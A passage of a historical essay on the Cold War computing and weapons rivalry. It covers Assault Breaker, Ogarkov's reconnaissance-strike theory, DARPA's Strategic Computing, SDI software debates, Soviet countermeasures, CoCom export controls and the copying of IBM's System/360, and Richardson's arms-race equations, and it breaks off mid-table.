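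The United States never fielded Assault Breaker as a single system. It would have made the Army depend on Air Force radar and required the Air Force to support missiles that might replace its own aircraft, and each service preferred to develop the parts it wanted. The radar became JSTARS, which the Air Force first used in the Gulf War of 1991. The Army's missile entered service with submunitions meant for use against soldiers and light equipment. The Army received a few anti-tank submunitions for the missile in 2002 and cancelled them the following year.

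### Ogarkov and the reconnaissance-strike complex

The Soviet General Staff took the idea more seriously than the American services did. Leese writes in *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* (2023) that the Soviets simulated Assault Breaker in a 1979 war game and found that it would ruin their plan for an offensive in Europe if it worked as advertised. His dates may be unreliable, because he has DARPA publicly demonstrating the technology in 1976, two years before the programme began. But if the war game was in 1979, the General Staff was testing its plans against a weapon that had not yet flown.

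Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, Chief of the General Staff from 1977 to 1984, and the officers around him based a theory on such projects. They called a system that joined sensors, computers and long-range precision weapons a reconnaissance-strike complex. Soviet military journals' main examples were American projects, including Assault Breaker and JSTARS. Previously, reconnaissance units reported a target to a headquarters, which passed it to the artillery or the air force, and by then the target had often moved. In a reconnaissance-strike complex, computers link the sensor directly to the weapon. Soviet air-defence officers had judged SAGE by the time it saved, and Ogarkov's officers applied much the same reasoning to the whole battlefield.

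In a 1984 statement quoted by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) in Washington, Ogarkov said that the new conventional weapons would be at least ten times as destructive as existing ones and nearly as effective as weapons of mass destruction. This mattered for the nuclear rivalry because he had come to regard nuclear war as too unstable to be of any use. If conventional weapons could destroy an army, the side that had them could win in Europe without using nuclear weapons.

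The American projects only partly explain the Soviet theory. Soviet officers needed faster control systems anyway, because their own tanks, artillery and missiles were gaining range. There is also evidence that in about 1977, before Assault Breaker began, the Soviet Union adopted the aim of fighting a purely conventional war. Ogarkov wanted more money for conventional forces and better work from the arms industry, so he had reason to stress American progress, as Lavrentyev had when he asked for computers in 1947. Ogarkov was less successful than Lavrentyev. The leadership removed him in September 1984, and Leese attributes this mainly to his persistent demands for money. The American plans prompted a good deal of Soviet theory, but there is less evidence that they changed the Soviet budget.

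In the early 1990s the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition, had an Army officer, Andrew Krepinevich, examine whether the Soviet theorists had been right. American strategists were soon writing about a "revolution in military affairs", an idea based partly on Soviet analysis of American weapons, most of which did not yet exist when the Soviets wrote about them.

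### What Leslie Gelb remembered

The best-known statement attributed to Ogarkov comes from a conversation with Leslie Gelb, a former State Department official who reported on national security for the *New York Times*. Gelb described the conversation in an August 1992 column, which Leese quotes. As Gelb remembered it, Ogarkov told him in 1983 that the Soviet Union could not equal the quality of American weapons for a generation or two, because modern military power depended on computers. Ogarkov said that small children in America played with computers, while some offices in the Soviet Defence Ministry had none. He said the Soviet Union could not catch up without an economic revolution, and he wondered whether it could have one without a political revolution.

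Gelb published this nine years after the conversation, by which time the Soviet Union had dissolved, and his story changed in later tellings. In an interview later in the 1990s, he linked the meeting to his return to the newspaper in 1981 and said the children were three years old. In a 2011 article excerpted in RealClearWorld's *Reagan's Cold War Victory a Myth* (2011), he dated it to March 1983 and quoted Ogarkov as saying, "The Cold War is over, and you have won," which is much blunter than anything in the passage Leese quotes. The detail about children is also suspicious. Home computers in 1983 were expensive and mostly worked by typed commands, which few three-year-olds could manage, so Gelb may have added the detail from a later period.

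Ogarkov was alive in 1992 and could have objected to the column, though he may never have seen it. He was making the same argument about computers in print at the time, so he probably did tell Gelb that the Soviet Union was falling behind. The exact words and the remark about political revolution have much less support. If the date given in 2011 is right, the conversation took place in the same month that Reagan announced his missile shield, so it's poor evidence of how the Soviet military reacted to the shield.

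### DARPA's Strategic Computing programme

Assault Breaker used little artificial intelligence, and only in the submunitions, which had to recognise tanks. In October 1983 DARPA announced a much more ambitious programme. Its published plan, *Strategic computing*, proposed using recent advances in AI, computer science and microelectronics to create a new generation of "machine-intelligence technology" for critical problems in defence. DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years, and *Computer Intelligence*, an article of the time, called the effort a billion-dollar programme.

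The plan named one application for each of the main armed services. The Army would get an autonomous land vehicle that could find its own way across country. The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate", a set of programs to help a fighter pilot keep track of his aircraft and the battle. The Navy would get a system to help the commander of an aircraft-carrier group plan and fight. DARPA derived technical targets from these applications. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot’s Associate and Battle Management*, the speech targets included understanding a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office and 500 in a noisy place, such as a cockpit.

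DARPA's leaders disagreed about what the applications were for. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, wanted to build up the basic technology and expected uses to follow. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, wanted to start with something like the pilot's associate and develop the technology it required. *What is DARPA's Strategic Computing Program?* (2019) quotes the historian Alex Roland's account of the dispute. Cooper believed, correctly, that Congress would pay for specific weapons more readily than for research. The plan kept both aims, and the tension between them troubled the programme for much of its life.

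Japan was the rival that worried Congress most. In 1982 the Japanese government began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that would draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge. American politicians feared that Japan would do to the computer industry what it had done to cars and consumer electronics, and Roland stresses how much the project worried Congress. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* adds that the more hawkish Republicans saw the Soviet Union as the larger danger and the American programme as a way to counter it.

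In the argument for Strategic Computing, Japan was the reason to hurry the research, and the Soviet Union was the enemy that the vehicle, the pilot and the carrier group would presumably have to fight. The CIA had judged Soviet AI to be about level with American work in 1964, but nearly twenty years later Americans feared competition in AI from Japan, an ally. Strategic Computing is therefore weak evidence that the superpowers were reacting to each other, even though a military agency paid for it and chose military uses.

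Results fell well short of the plan. In its first public trial, in 1985, the land vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at walking pace. Time reported that it confused shadows with logs, wobbled as it approached gates and got confused at intersections. Its vision system needed nearly ten billion instructions a second, about ten times what supercomputers could then do. DARPA gave up on the vehicle by the end of the decade. The pilot's associate ran in simulators but never entered service. The Navy project did best, because it included a program that helped the Pacific Fleet's headquarters work out which ships could replace one another, a problem of scheduling more than of combat.

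The work Kahn had argued for produced more results. The programme helped to pay for parallel computers, which divide a problem among many processors, and for a service that let university researchers have their own chips made cheaply. By the late 1980s DARPA had shifted its emphasis from artificial intelligence to faster computers.

### A Soviet project called START

In 1985 the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the State Committee for Science and Technology set up a temporary research team in Novosibirsk called START, unrelated to the arms treaty of the same name. The computer scientist Vadim Kotov led it for its three years. The team worked on parallel computers, programming tools and AI. It produced the Kronos, a 32-bit processor and workstation of Soviet design, and prototypes of a parallel machine called MARS.

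START resembled the foreign programmes in subject and timing. People at the time described it as Soviet work on fifth-generation computers, a term the Japanese had made famous, which suggests a link to Japan. There is little evidence that it was a reply to DARPA, except that it began two years after Strategic Computing. The ideas also appear to be older than either programme, since Kotov and the mathematician Guri Marchuk had published the design principles of MARS in 1978. The Japanese example may have helped them get money for work they already wanted to do.

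START was also tiny by comparison. When its three years ended, the team dispersed, and Soviet factories did not take up the Kronos in significant numbers.

### A missile shield and its software

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The next year the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), often called Star Wars, to organise the research. Its planners imagined several layers of defence. Lasers or interceptors in orbit would attack missiles while their engines were still burning, and other weapons would attack the warheads in space and again as they entered the atmosphere.

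Computers would have had to run the whole shield. Because a missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, the first layer would have had to detect hundreds of launches, aim and fire within that time. The M-40 had guided one interceptor to one warhead, but if 1,000 missiles each released ten warheads and 30 decoys, the shield would have had to track 40,000 objects, decide which were warheads, assign weapons to them, check which had been hit and pass the survivors on to the next layer. A government panel estimated in 1984 that this would take six to ten million lines of code.

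David Parnas, a software engineer who had advised the US Navy for years and did not object to military work in general, joined a panel set up to advise SDI on computing. He resigned in June 1985 and explained why in a set of short essays published that year. He began by contrasting programs with other engineered things. If a bridge holds a 10-tonne lorry and a 20-tonne lorry, engineers can be confident that it will hold a 15-tonne one, because its behaviour changes smoothly with the load. But changing a single digit can send a program down a path that nobody has tried. A program with 300 independent yes-or-no conditions can be in more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so testing covers a negligible fraction of them.

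Ordinary software nevertheless becomes fairly reliable, because people use it, find the errors and correct them. Parnas argued that this could not happen with a missile shield. Nobody could know in advance exactly how Soviet missiles and decoys would behave, since the Soviets would try to keep that secret and might change them. No realistic test of the whole system was possible short of a nuclear war, and the war would last perhaps half an hour, too little time for programmers to find and correct a mistake. He did not think AI would help. The AI programs then in fashion copied the rules of thumb of human experts, and programmers added rules whenever the existing ones didn't cover a case. Such programs were even harder to predict than ordinary ones.

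Parnas thought that building the shield anyway would make both countries worse off. The United States could never trust it enough to give up its missiles, but the Soviet Union would have to assume that it might work and would build more missiles to get through it. McNamara's reasoning about planners and the worst plausible case therefore applied even to a system that its own engineers would not trust.

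The rest of the panel, under the computer scientist Danny Cohen, replied in a report at the end of 1985. They agreed with the criticism that a system run by one tightly coordinated program could not be built reliably, so they proposed dividing the defence into many groups of weapons that could fight almost independently. Each group would have simpler software, engineers could test it separately, and the failure of one would not bring down the others. Some groups would shoot at the same target, but this waste would be a smaller problem than the coordination needed to avoid it. Other defenders of SDI pointed to the American telephone network, a huge distributed system that worked nearly all the time.

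Dividing the system reduces the problem, but the groups would still have to exchange some data, and if they ran copies of the same program they would share its errors. On 15 January 1990, for example, one programming error in AT&T's long-distance telephone switches caused them to knock each other out repeatedly for nine hours, without any attack. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had already concluded that there was a significant chance the shield would fail catastrophically in its first battle.

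The argument depends partly on what the shield was for. If the Soviet Union fired 10,000 warheads and the defence stopped 99 per cent of them, 100 would still explode, and nuclear weapons would be far from obsolete. If the aim was only to make the Soviets doubt that a first strike would succeed, the defence could miss many more. By 1987 the Pentagon was justifying SDI largely by this more modest aim, which made the software more feasible but abandoned Reagan's promise. In May that year, an interceptor destroyed a Lance battlefield missile over New Mexico. The Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Missile Weapon Undergoes Successful Flight Test* (1987) put their closing speed at more than four times the speed of sound, roughly a fifth of the speed of an ICBM warhead alone.

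### What the Soviet documents show

Moscow first denounced Reagan's speech as an attempt to take away the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate. Using the papers of Vitalii Kataev, the Central Committee adviser, Podvig finds in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* that very little happened inside the government at first. The commission that supervised the defence industry planned about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and none dealt with the American plan. The commission also appointed a group under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess laser and particle-beam weapons. The group concluded that even prototype weapons were unlikely before about 2000. In 1978 the Soviet Union had closed down its own project to shoot at warheads with lasers, so Soviet experts had some experience to go on.

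The defence industry was more enthusiastic because it saw a chance to fund its own projects. Its ministries put together two large programmes, which the government approved on 15 July 1985. D-20 covered ground-based missile defence. It included the new A-135 system for Moscow, large computers, sensors to tell warheads from decoys, and a scheme called Sambo that would have fired metal rods at warheads just above a missile silo. SK-1000 covered space weapons, such as the Skif laser satellite, space mines and interceptors to attack American satellites. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union decided to deploy its own shield.

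Most of these projects were older than SDI, although together they look like a large-scale imitation of it. Work on Skif began in 1976, and the government approved the A-135 and its planned successor in 1978. The ministries put nearly all their satellites and rockets into SK-1000, probably because it was easier to get money for anything connected with SDI. Another anti-satellite weapon, a missile launched from a MiG-31 fighter, was clearly a response to an American weapon. The government ordered it two weeks after the second test, in November 1984, of a similar American missile that was not part of SDI.

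The politics around the Skif laser satellite changed quickly. In 1985 the Soviet government ordered a mock-up into orbit as early as 1986. By the time it was nearly ready, the Soviet side had argued for strict limits on testing missile defences in space, at the October 1986 Reykjavik summit between Mikhail Gorbachev and Reagan. Launching a Soviet space weapon would have been embarrassing, so early in 1987 officials cancelled the experiments that looked most like weapons tests. The Politburo, the Party's top committee, allowed the launch only at the last moment. The rocket worked on 15 May 1987, but an error in the satellite's guidance software kept the mock-up from reaching orbit. By September all work on its successor had stopped.

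### Cheap ways round the shield

Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked the Defence Ministry and the arms industry to speed up work on countermeasures. This led to two programmes, which went to the Defence Council in July 1987. Most of the measures used technology the Soviet Union already had.

| American defence | Soviet countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Weapons in orbit that attack missiles while their engines burn | Faster-burning engines; missile bodies with heat-absorbing coatings, or that rotate so a laser cannot heat one spot for long |
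| The same weapons, facing a large attack | An SS-18 with eight separate second stages, so that one missile becomes eight targets much earlier |
| Sensors and interceptors that attack warheads in space | New decoys; warheads that manoeuvre or glide |
| The satellites that carry the sensors and weapons | Interceptors launched by rockets from the ground |

The last row shows why the Soviets could expect to spend less than the Americans. A satellite follows a predictable path and may cost far more than the rocket that destroys it. One plan would have put interceptors on existing SS-19 missiles, and officials once discussed a force of 100.

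The Soviet government did not deploy any of the measures for helping missiles get past the shield. It held them in reserve in case the arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty, and it could only build them into the next generation of its existing missiles, due in the mid-1990s. Three projects reached flight tests by 1990: a gliding warhead called Albatros and two ground-launched anti-satellite systems. One of the anti-satellite systems entered service in April 1991 and left it in August 1993. In 2004, more than ten years after the United States had ended SDI, Russia tested the glider again and presented it as an answer to a new American missile defence.

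Podvig argues that the plans mattered because they reassured Soviet leaders. Once the military could explain how it would defeat the shield, and at what cost, the leaders no longer had to stop SDI before cutting their own missiles. In 1987 they in effect dropped the issue and signed the treaty that eliminated the Pershing II and other intermediate-range missiles. Podvig concludes that SDI did not hasten the end of the Cold War, and that it hindered disarmament by strengthening the people in Moscow who wanted to continue the arms race. He also finds no sign that the Soviet response strained the economy, because the expensive projects already existed and most of the new ones never got beyond paper.

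### The case that SDI helped to end the Cold War

SDI could have given Soviet leaders a reason to end the arms race even if the shield never worked and they spent nothing on copying it. This is a better argument for crediting Reagan than the claim, sometimes made, that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union, which Podvig's evidence easily refutes. The Soviet economy already carried a much heavier military burden than the American one. SDI would have moved the competition into sensors, lasers and computers, where the Soviet Union was weakest and where Ogarkov had been warning that it could not keep up. A leader who saw this coming had a strong reason to end the competition before the next round began. Leese argues that SDI, the publicity for weapons like Assault Breaker and tighter limits on selling computers to the Soviet Union together convinced Moscow that it was losing.

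Several facts support this. Gorbachev made SDI a central issue at the Geneva summit in 1985 and again at Reykjavik, which would be odd if he thought it harmless. At Reykjavik he offered very deep cuts in nuclear weapons, then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. Eduard Shevardnadze, his foreign minister, later wrote that the Soviet leaders found they could achieve nothing without normal relations with the United States. Podvig himself says that the political leaders could not hold back their own defence industry and did not trust themselves to control what it might build, which gave them another reason to want the American programme stopped. And most of his evidence comes from papers about weapons projects, which are unlikely to record a leader's reasons for reforming the country.

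The main problem with the claim that fear of SDI forced Soviet concessions is timing. The concessions should have come when the fear was greatest, but Soviet positions in the arms talks hardly changed between 1983 and early 1985, and the breakthrough of 1987 came after Soviet experts had decided that they could defeat the shield cheaply. Podvig also finds that moving resources to the civilian economy became a prominent subject in the internal discussions only in about 1988, after the main decisions about SDI had been made. An opinion piece by the History News Network argues that relations with Moscow stayed frozen until 1985, and that the Soviet government at first answered Reagan's build-up with more weapons.

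At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered cuts in strategic forces on condition that SDI was limited. The offer can be read as a trade, but Podvig writes that Moscow never considered one. In Podvig's account, Soviet leaders wanted the cuts anyway and regarded SDI as an obstacle to them. Their later behaviour fits Podvig's reading better, because they went ahead with cuts after they stopped insisting on the limits. Leese reports that the CIA let the KGB steal documents meant to convince it that American laser weapons were close to working. If so, the deception did not persuade the Soviet scientists whose job was to assess such weapons.

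Leese's wider claim, that Soviet leaders knew they were falling behind in computing and worried about it, is more plausible than the narrower one about SDI. But Ogarkov was already arguing that the Soviet Union was falling behind before Reagan's speech, and the lag would have existed without a missile shield. When Gorbachev took office in 1985, Soviet factories were still building copies of an IBM design from the 1960s.

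## Embargo, purchase and copying: the contest over the computers themselves

The Soviet government decided at the end of 1967 to copy IBM's System/360. At the time Soviet buyers could legally get only small Western computers, because the United States and its allies had agreed on a list of goods they would not sell to communist countries, managed through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), a body of NATO countries and Japan. Over the next 15 years the Soviet Union copied, bought and stole Western computers, and the United States repeatedly changed the export rules.

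### How CoCom controlled computers

CoCom was a voluntary body, and each government licensed its own exporters. According to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, CoCom's early list included typewriters. By the early 1970s the list had more than 500 items. The United States kept a longer list of its own, which in 1968 covered 1,300 categories of goods that CoCom did not restrict. East Europeans could buy 1,100 of them from America's allies.

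A CoCom member that wanted to sell an item on its list had to ask the others for an exception, and any of them could block it. Leese cites a CIA memorandum that records no such requests before 1967 and 32 in the first seven months of 1970.

CoCom's main test for computers was the processing data rate, a measure of how many bits a machine could handle each second. Under its 1967 rules, CoCom refused any computer with a rate of eight million or more, which ruled out every System/360 model except the smallest. The best Soviet computer, the BESM-6, had a rate of 13 million, so CoCom was banning machines slower than one Soviet engineers had already built. The limit still mattered, because Soviet industry made few BESM-6s and the country needed ordinary computers in large numbers. The CIA estimated that Soviet factories made 800 computers in 1970 and American factories made 16,000.

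### The decision to copy IBM

On 30 December 1967 the Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers ordered a large expansion of computer production, partly with imported Western technology. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010), a history thesis on 1960s export controls, treats this "make-or-take" decision as the turning point for Soviet computing. Premier Alexei Kosygin had prepared the way in 1966 by telling a Party congress that buying foreign patent rights could save hundreds of millions of roubles in research.

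The System/360 was attractive because it was a family of large and small computers that all used the same instructions, so a customer could move to a bigger machine without rewriting programs. Most Soviet computers could not run each other's programs, and a Soviet machine that used IBM's instructions could also run software written for IBM's customers.

Some of the best Soviet specialists objected to copying the System/360. Sergei Lebedev, who had built the first Soviet computers, thought the country should follow its own path. Mikhail Sulim, a deputy minister of the radio industry, had discussed cooperation with the West German firm Siemens and the British firm ICL in 1966. He warned that the System/360 was already obsolete and resigned in 1970 after losing the argument. The military considered copying a security risk and an embarrassment.

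The Soviet Union and its East European allies built the copies together as the Unified System, usually called Ryad ("row"). The allies could buy Western parts and equipment that CoCom denied the Soviet Union, and each ally was to acquire different pieces. The first Ryad machines appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the System/370. The Soviet plan for 1971 to 1975 called for 20,000 computers, a level the industry reached only in the late 1970s. In 1967 IBM was installing more than 1,200 System/360s a month, a rate that would supply 20,000 in less than a year and a half.

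Ryad is the clearest case of Soviet emulation in computing, because the Soviet government deliberately chose a particular American model to copy. Its reasons are harder to establish. Cappiello argues that export controls shaped the choice. Shortly before the decision, the United States had begun to allow licences for production lines for low-performance computers in Eastern Europe, and she takes the timing as a sign that the two were connected.

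The relaxation of the embargo may have made copying the System/360 look cheaper, but it cannot have been the source of the idea. Soviet engineers had already tried to use the System/360's instructions in 1966, in a computer called the M-2000, which failed because of faulty circuits. Planners wanted compatible computers mainly to run the economy, so the decision to copy was a response to the American lead in computing rather than to an American weapon.

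### Computers with inspectors attached

Copying did not supply enough large machines, so the Soviet Union also tried to buy them. Western governments were more willing to sell during détente, the relaxation of tension in the early 1970s. The first big test was a British offer of two ICL computers to a physics institute at Serpukhov, which the United States blocked in November 1970. Edward Heath, the British Prime Minister, persuaded President Nixon to reconsider, and in May 1971 Nixon agreed on condition that Western inspectors could check how the institute used the machines. The historian Mario Daniels describes the episode in an article reprinted by DAAD (2024), the German academic exchange service.

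The inspection rules became known as safeguards. (Cappiello dates the first safeguards to the sale of a British computer in 1949, but no British company delivered a computer before 1951.) The buyer had to give Western specialists free access to the computer, and sometimes a Western engineer lived near it for years. The computer recorded everything it calculated, and American intelligence analysts examined the records. The seller also limited the stock of spare parts, so the computer would eventually break down if the Soviets stopped cooperating. ICL spent £60,000 to £80,000 a year on the checks at Serpukhov.

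The Soviet government accepted all this without protest, although it kept international nuclear inspectors out of the country until 1986. In March 1974 the White House made safeguards standard for large computers and raised the speed threshold for special scrutiny of exports from eight million to 32 million bits a second. The table gives the main cases.

| Computer and buyer | Rate (million bits a second) | Decision |
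|---|---|---|
| BESM-6, the best Soviet computer | 13 | None needed |
| IBM 370/145 for Intourist, the tourist agency | 24.5 | Approved in 1976 |
| IBM 370/158 for the Kama truck factory | 44 | Approved in 1975 |
| ICL 1906A for Serpukhov | 44 | Approved in 1971 |
| Two IBM 370/158s for Intourist | 88 | Refused in 1975 |
| Control Data Cyber 76 for the Moscow weather centre | 723.5 | Refused in 1977 |

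The Cyber 76 was more than 16 times as powerful as the computer at the truck factory. Moscow was one of three world centres for processing weather data and had only one BESM-6. But the American military used the Cyber 76 to design nuclear weapons and break codes, so the question was whether inspectors would notice if the Soviets did the same.

In 1971 American experts concluded that secretly diverting less than a quarter of a computer's time would not be worth the trouble, and that inspectors would probably notice a larger diversion. In 1976 a new panel set a much stricter standard. It argued that the Soviets could run undetectable jobs of a tenth of a second each until they added up to an important calculation.

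Control Data replied that stealing ten hours of computer time a month in jobs of a tenth of a second each would take 360,000 jobs a month, or 12,000 a day, and the records would show them. The company estimated that some of the American government's nuclear work took 450 hours on a Cyber 76, which would take the Soviets 45 months at that rate. The company wanted the sale, but its sums are correct. The panel's argument was stronger for code-breaking or missile calculations that needed much less time, though the BESM-6 could already do many of those.

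The standard changed partly because American politics had changed, although nobody had caught the Soviets breaking a safeguard agreement. Phenomenal World's *Supercomputer* (2021) links the Pentagon's harder line to Donald Rumsfeld's appointment as Secretary of Defense in November 1975. Arms talks were stalled, and Soviet and Cuban involvement in Angola was turning Americans against détente.

### From machines to know-how

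In February 1976 a Pentagon panel under J. Fred Bucy, a physicist who became president of the chip maker Texas Instruments that April, challenged this approach. It argued that governments should control knowledge of how to design and manufacture things, more than the things themselves. The panel thought a rival learned little from taking a finished product apart, and that the greatest danger was a contract that supplied designs and manufacturing methods along with people to teach them. A government could recall an inspector or withhold spare parts after a sale, but it could not take back what foreign engineers had learned.

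By this reasoning, a finished computer should be among the safer things to sell. The panel nevertheless opposed large computer sales because they helped the Soviets train programmers and learn to manage complicated systems. Daniels notes the tension between these positions. Bucy's panel also distrusted safeguards because sellers had to report their own customers' violations.

Ryad partly supports the panel's view of copying, since Soviet engineers spent years reproducing IBM's machines and did not catch up with IBM. The panel's fear about exporting finished computers has less support. Soviet programmers would learn something about large databases from running an airline's bookings, but very little about making chips. Still, the Defense Department adopted the panel's recommendations in August 1977, and Congress wrote some of them into the Export Administration Act of 1979. Under the act, officials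 were to consider what a technology could do for the Soviet military, even if the buyer had a civilian use for it.

### What Farewell revealed

The Soviet Union had meanwhile set up a large operation to steal Western technology. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) dates the KGB's Directorate T, which collected Western science and technology, to 1970. Its officers abroad were known as Line X. Gus Weiss, an economist on the White House staff, suspected a coordinated effort early on, but according to SpyTalk he later recalled that American intelligence had "no evidence and no sources" on such a plan.

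The evidence came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom the French code-named Farewell. He photographed 4,000 KGB documents on the programme, and President François Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in the summer of 1981, according to *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996). Reagan was already hostile to détente, and his administration added technologies to the CoCom list, tightened licensing and imposed American controls on computer equipment for the Soviet oil and gas industry.

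For over a decade, the Soviet lag had led to copying and buying, and Western alarm about the buying and stealing had led to tighter controls. The effect of those controls on Soviet policy is the least documented part of this history. Leese thinks Soviet leaders turned to large-scale theft because they expected the West to stop selling, and the timing of Directorate T's creation fits, since the Americans refused two large computer sales in 1970. But he also traces Soviet industrial espionage to 1924, and the KGB went on stealing in the years when sales were easiest. The embargo probably made theft more valuable but was not the reason for it.

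### The disputed pipeline explosion

The Americans used the Farewell documents to work out what the KGB wanted and to supply false or faulty versions. In 2004 the columnist William Safire wrote that software sabotaged by the CIA had caused a huge explosion in Siberia (Taipei Times, 2004). In the usual version of the story, the KGB stole a program for controlling a gas pipeline, and hidden faults in it raised the pressure until the pipeline blew up in 1982.

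Safire had known Weiss since the Nixon administration, but he published the claim more than 20 years after the event. Vasily Pchelintsev, a former KGB officer who had worked in the region, denied it soon afterwards, though he had some reason to protect his old service's reputation. Intel Today's *The Farewell Dossier* (2025) quotes Weiss's argument that the Americans could not lose, because if the KGB learned of the sabotage, it would distrust everything Line X had collected. The operation therefore made sense whether or not anything exploded. There is good evidence that Americans deceived the KGB, but the explosion remains unproven.

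### Did the embargo slow Soviet weapons?

The Soviet military had opposed the decision to copy IBM and had its own money for computing, so it went on ordering original designs instead of depending on Ryad. The best-known are the Elbrus computers, which Lebedev's institute developed under his successor, Vsevolod Burtsev. An Elbrus combined up to ten processors that shared memory. The Elbrus-2 appeared in the mid-1980s and ran Moscow's A-135 missile defence. Its design resembled that of the large computers made by the American company Burroughs, but it was not a copy.

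An embargo on finished computers could therefore do little to the main Soviet strategic systems. It may have done more harm by restricting parts. The Soviet Union had almost no microchip industry in the mid-1960s, and military designers needed small, reliable chips whatever computer they were building. Western controls on chip-making equipment probably slowed their work and raised their costs, and smugglers ran an illegal trade in semiconductor technology from 1977 to 1980. But it is hard to name a Soviet weapon that the embargo delayed. Soviet missiles got digital guidance computers about 12 years after the Minuteman did, but no American government would have sold the Soviets missile computers even without an embargo.

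The Soviet military caused some of its own trouble with computers. Each group worked in secret and designed machines for its own project, and often only tens or hundreds of each were built. Vladimir Lipayev, a Soviet specialist in military software, called the result a "zoo" of computers, many of which solved the same problems. Some military computers still used vacuum tubes well into the 1970s. The embargo may have mattered more for precision weapons, which needed large numbers of computers and which Ogarkov thought the Soviet Union could not match.

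### Why the lag lasted

Leese argues that the Soviet Union lost the computer race because it bought and stole technology instead of creating it. In his account, Soviet planners cut back their own development because the West seemed willing to supply the technology instead. Some researchers did leave the field after 1967 as money for independent work ran out. Some Western companies also wanted the communist countries to depend on them. Control Data had a strategy in Eastern Europe that it called "limiting indigenous development", with licence terms that discouraged its partners from doing their own research.

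But the Soviet lag began before the decision to copy. Soviet engineers introduced their own family of compatible computers, beginning with the Ural-10, in 1965. The machines were poorly designed, and factories made fewer than 1,000 Ural-10s. Copying also worked for some companies, including Japan's Fujitsu and Hitachi, which built successful IBM-compatible computers in the 1970s. They had access to Western technology, and their customers could buy from competitors.

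Cappiello blames both Western controls and Soviet institutions for the Soviet Union's difficulty in acquiring and using Western computer technology, but her evidence about the institutions is more specific. Soviet technical schools did not offer computing courses until 1969–70, and broken computers could go unrepaired for years. Some managers felt that buying a foreign licence meant admitting incompetence, so they bought part of a technology and tried to make the rest themselves. Cappiello also cites the economist David Dyker, who argued that Soviet industry had learned to make older products from manuals and by taking foreign ones apart, but that this stopped working when the important knowledge was in the heads of small, close teams. Bucy's panel had reached much the same conclusion.

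Leese is probably right that copying made the lag harder to close, because each Soviet model began with a design IBM had finished years before. His explanation works less well for the military institutes, which kept designing their own computers and had first claim on money and parts, but fell behind too.

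## How far action and reaction explain the record

Soviet officials named the American System/360 as the machine to copy, so there is little doubt about who influenced whom. The weapons are harder to explain, because most had causes at home as well as abroad. Researchers have compared the two countries' budgets and arsenals year by year to see whether one followed the other. Most of them began with two equations by the British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson.

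### Richardson's equations

Richardson (1881–1953) was a Quaker known for his work on the mathematics of weather. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, writes that he began describing the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Lord Grey, who had been Foreign Secretary when Britain entered that war, later wrote that arms on one side made arms on the other necessary. Richardson cited him and turned the idea into mathematics:

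dx/dt = ky - ax + g

dy/dt = lx - by + h

Here x and y are the arms levels of countries A and B, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which they change. The term ky is A's reaction to B's arms, and k measures how strongly A reacts. The term lx is B's reaction to A's arms. The terms -ax and -by represent fatigue, which makes it harder for a heavily armed country to keep arming. The constants g and h represent grievance, which makes a country arm even if its rival has no weapons.

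If B adds one unit of arms, A's level eventually settles k/a higher, and B responds by adding l/b times that increase. After one round, B has added another kl/(ab) units. If ab exceeds kl, each round is smaller than the last and the race is stable, but if kl exceeds ab, each round is larger and both sides' arms grow without limit.

In the table, each country starts by spending 5 (say, billions of dollars a year) and has a grievance of 10. In the stable race, each country's spending grows at first by 5 - 10 + 10 = 5 a year, where the terms are reaction, fatigue and grievance. Growth stops when both countries reach 10, because 10 - 20 + 10 = 0. In the runaway race, the countries react twice as strongly to each other and fatigue slows them half as much.

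| Years from the start | Stable race (k = l = 1, a = b = 2) | Runaway race (k = l = 2, a = b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 8.2 | 31 |
| 2 | 9.3 | 101 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 291 |

The equations leave out the budget, so no real country could follow the last column for long. Richardson suggested that runaway growth could lead to war, though it could also end in bankruptcy. He did not claim that governments had to behave this way, and wrote that the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

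### What the statistics found

Richardson tested the equations on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, which he took as support. That growth alone does not show that the alliances were reacting to each other, because spending would also have grown exponentially if each country's arms industry had been pushing up that country's military budget, or if both alliances had been responding to someone else.

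Later researchers therefore tried to estimate k and l directly. Roughly, they predicted each country's arms from its own figures for earlier years, then checked whether adding the rival's figures improved the prediction. *Arms Race Modeling* describes one such test on the military budgets of twelve pairs of countries commonly said to be in arms races. In most pairs, the two countries' spending was independent. Smith concludes that data on military spending or capability provide little evidence of stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan came closer than most to fitting such equations between 1962 and 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

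In *Defense budget interactions revisited*, Shishko (1977) re-estimated a model of American, Soviet and Chinese defence budgets for RAND, using new CIA figures for Soviet spending. Neither of the two statistical methods he tried gave estimates that could help the United States choose a strategy. The Soviet government did not publish what it really spent, so a model of Soviet reactions depends partly on how the CIA made its estimates.

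The most detailed result comes from a 1992 dissertation at the University of British Columbia. Aboughoushe, in *A micro approach to mathematical arms race analysis*, reports that most statistical research had found domestic forces behind both countries' arms. He thought this was because researchers had used models that were too simple and had lumped all weapons together. He built a more elaborate model and applied it to one kind of weapon at a time:

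| Warheads | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On ICBMs | 1960–71 | Strong interaction, but not equally strong on both sides |
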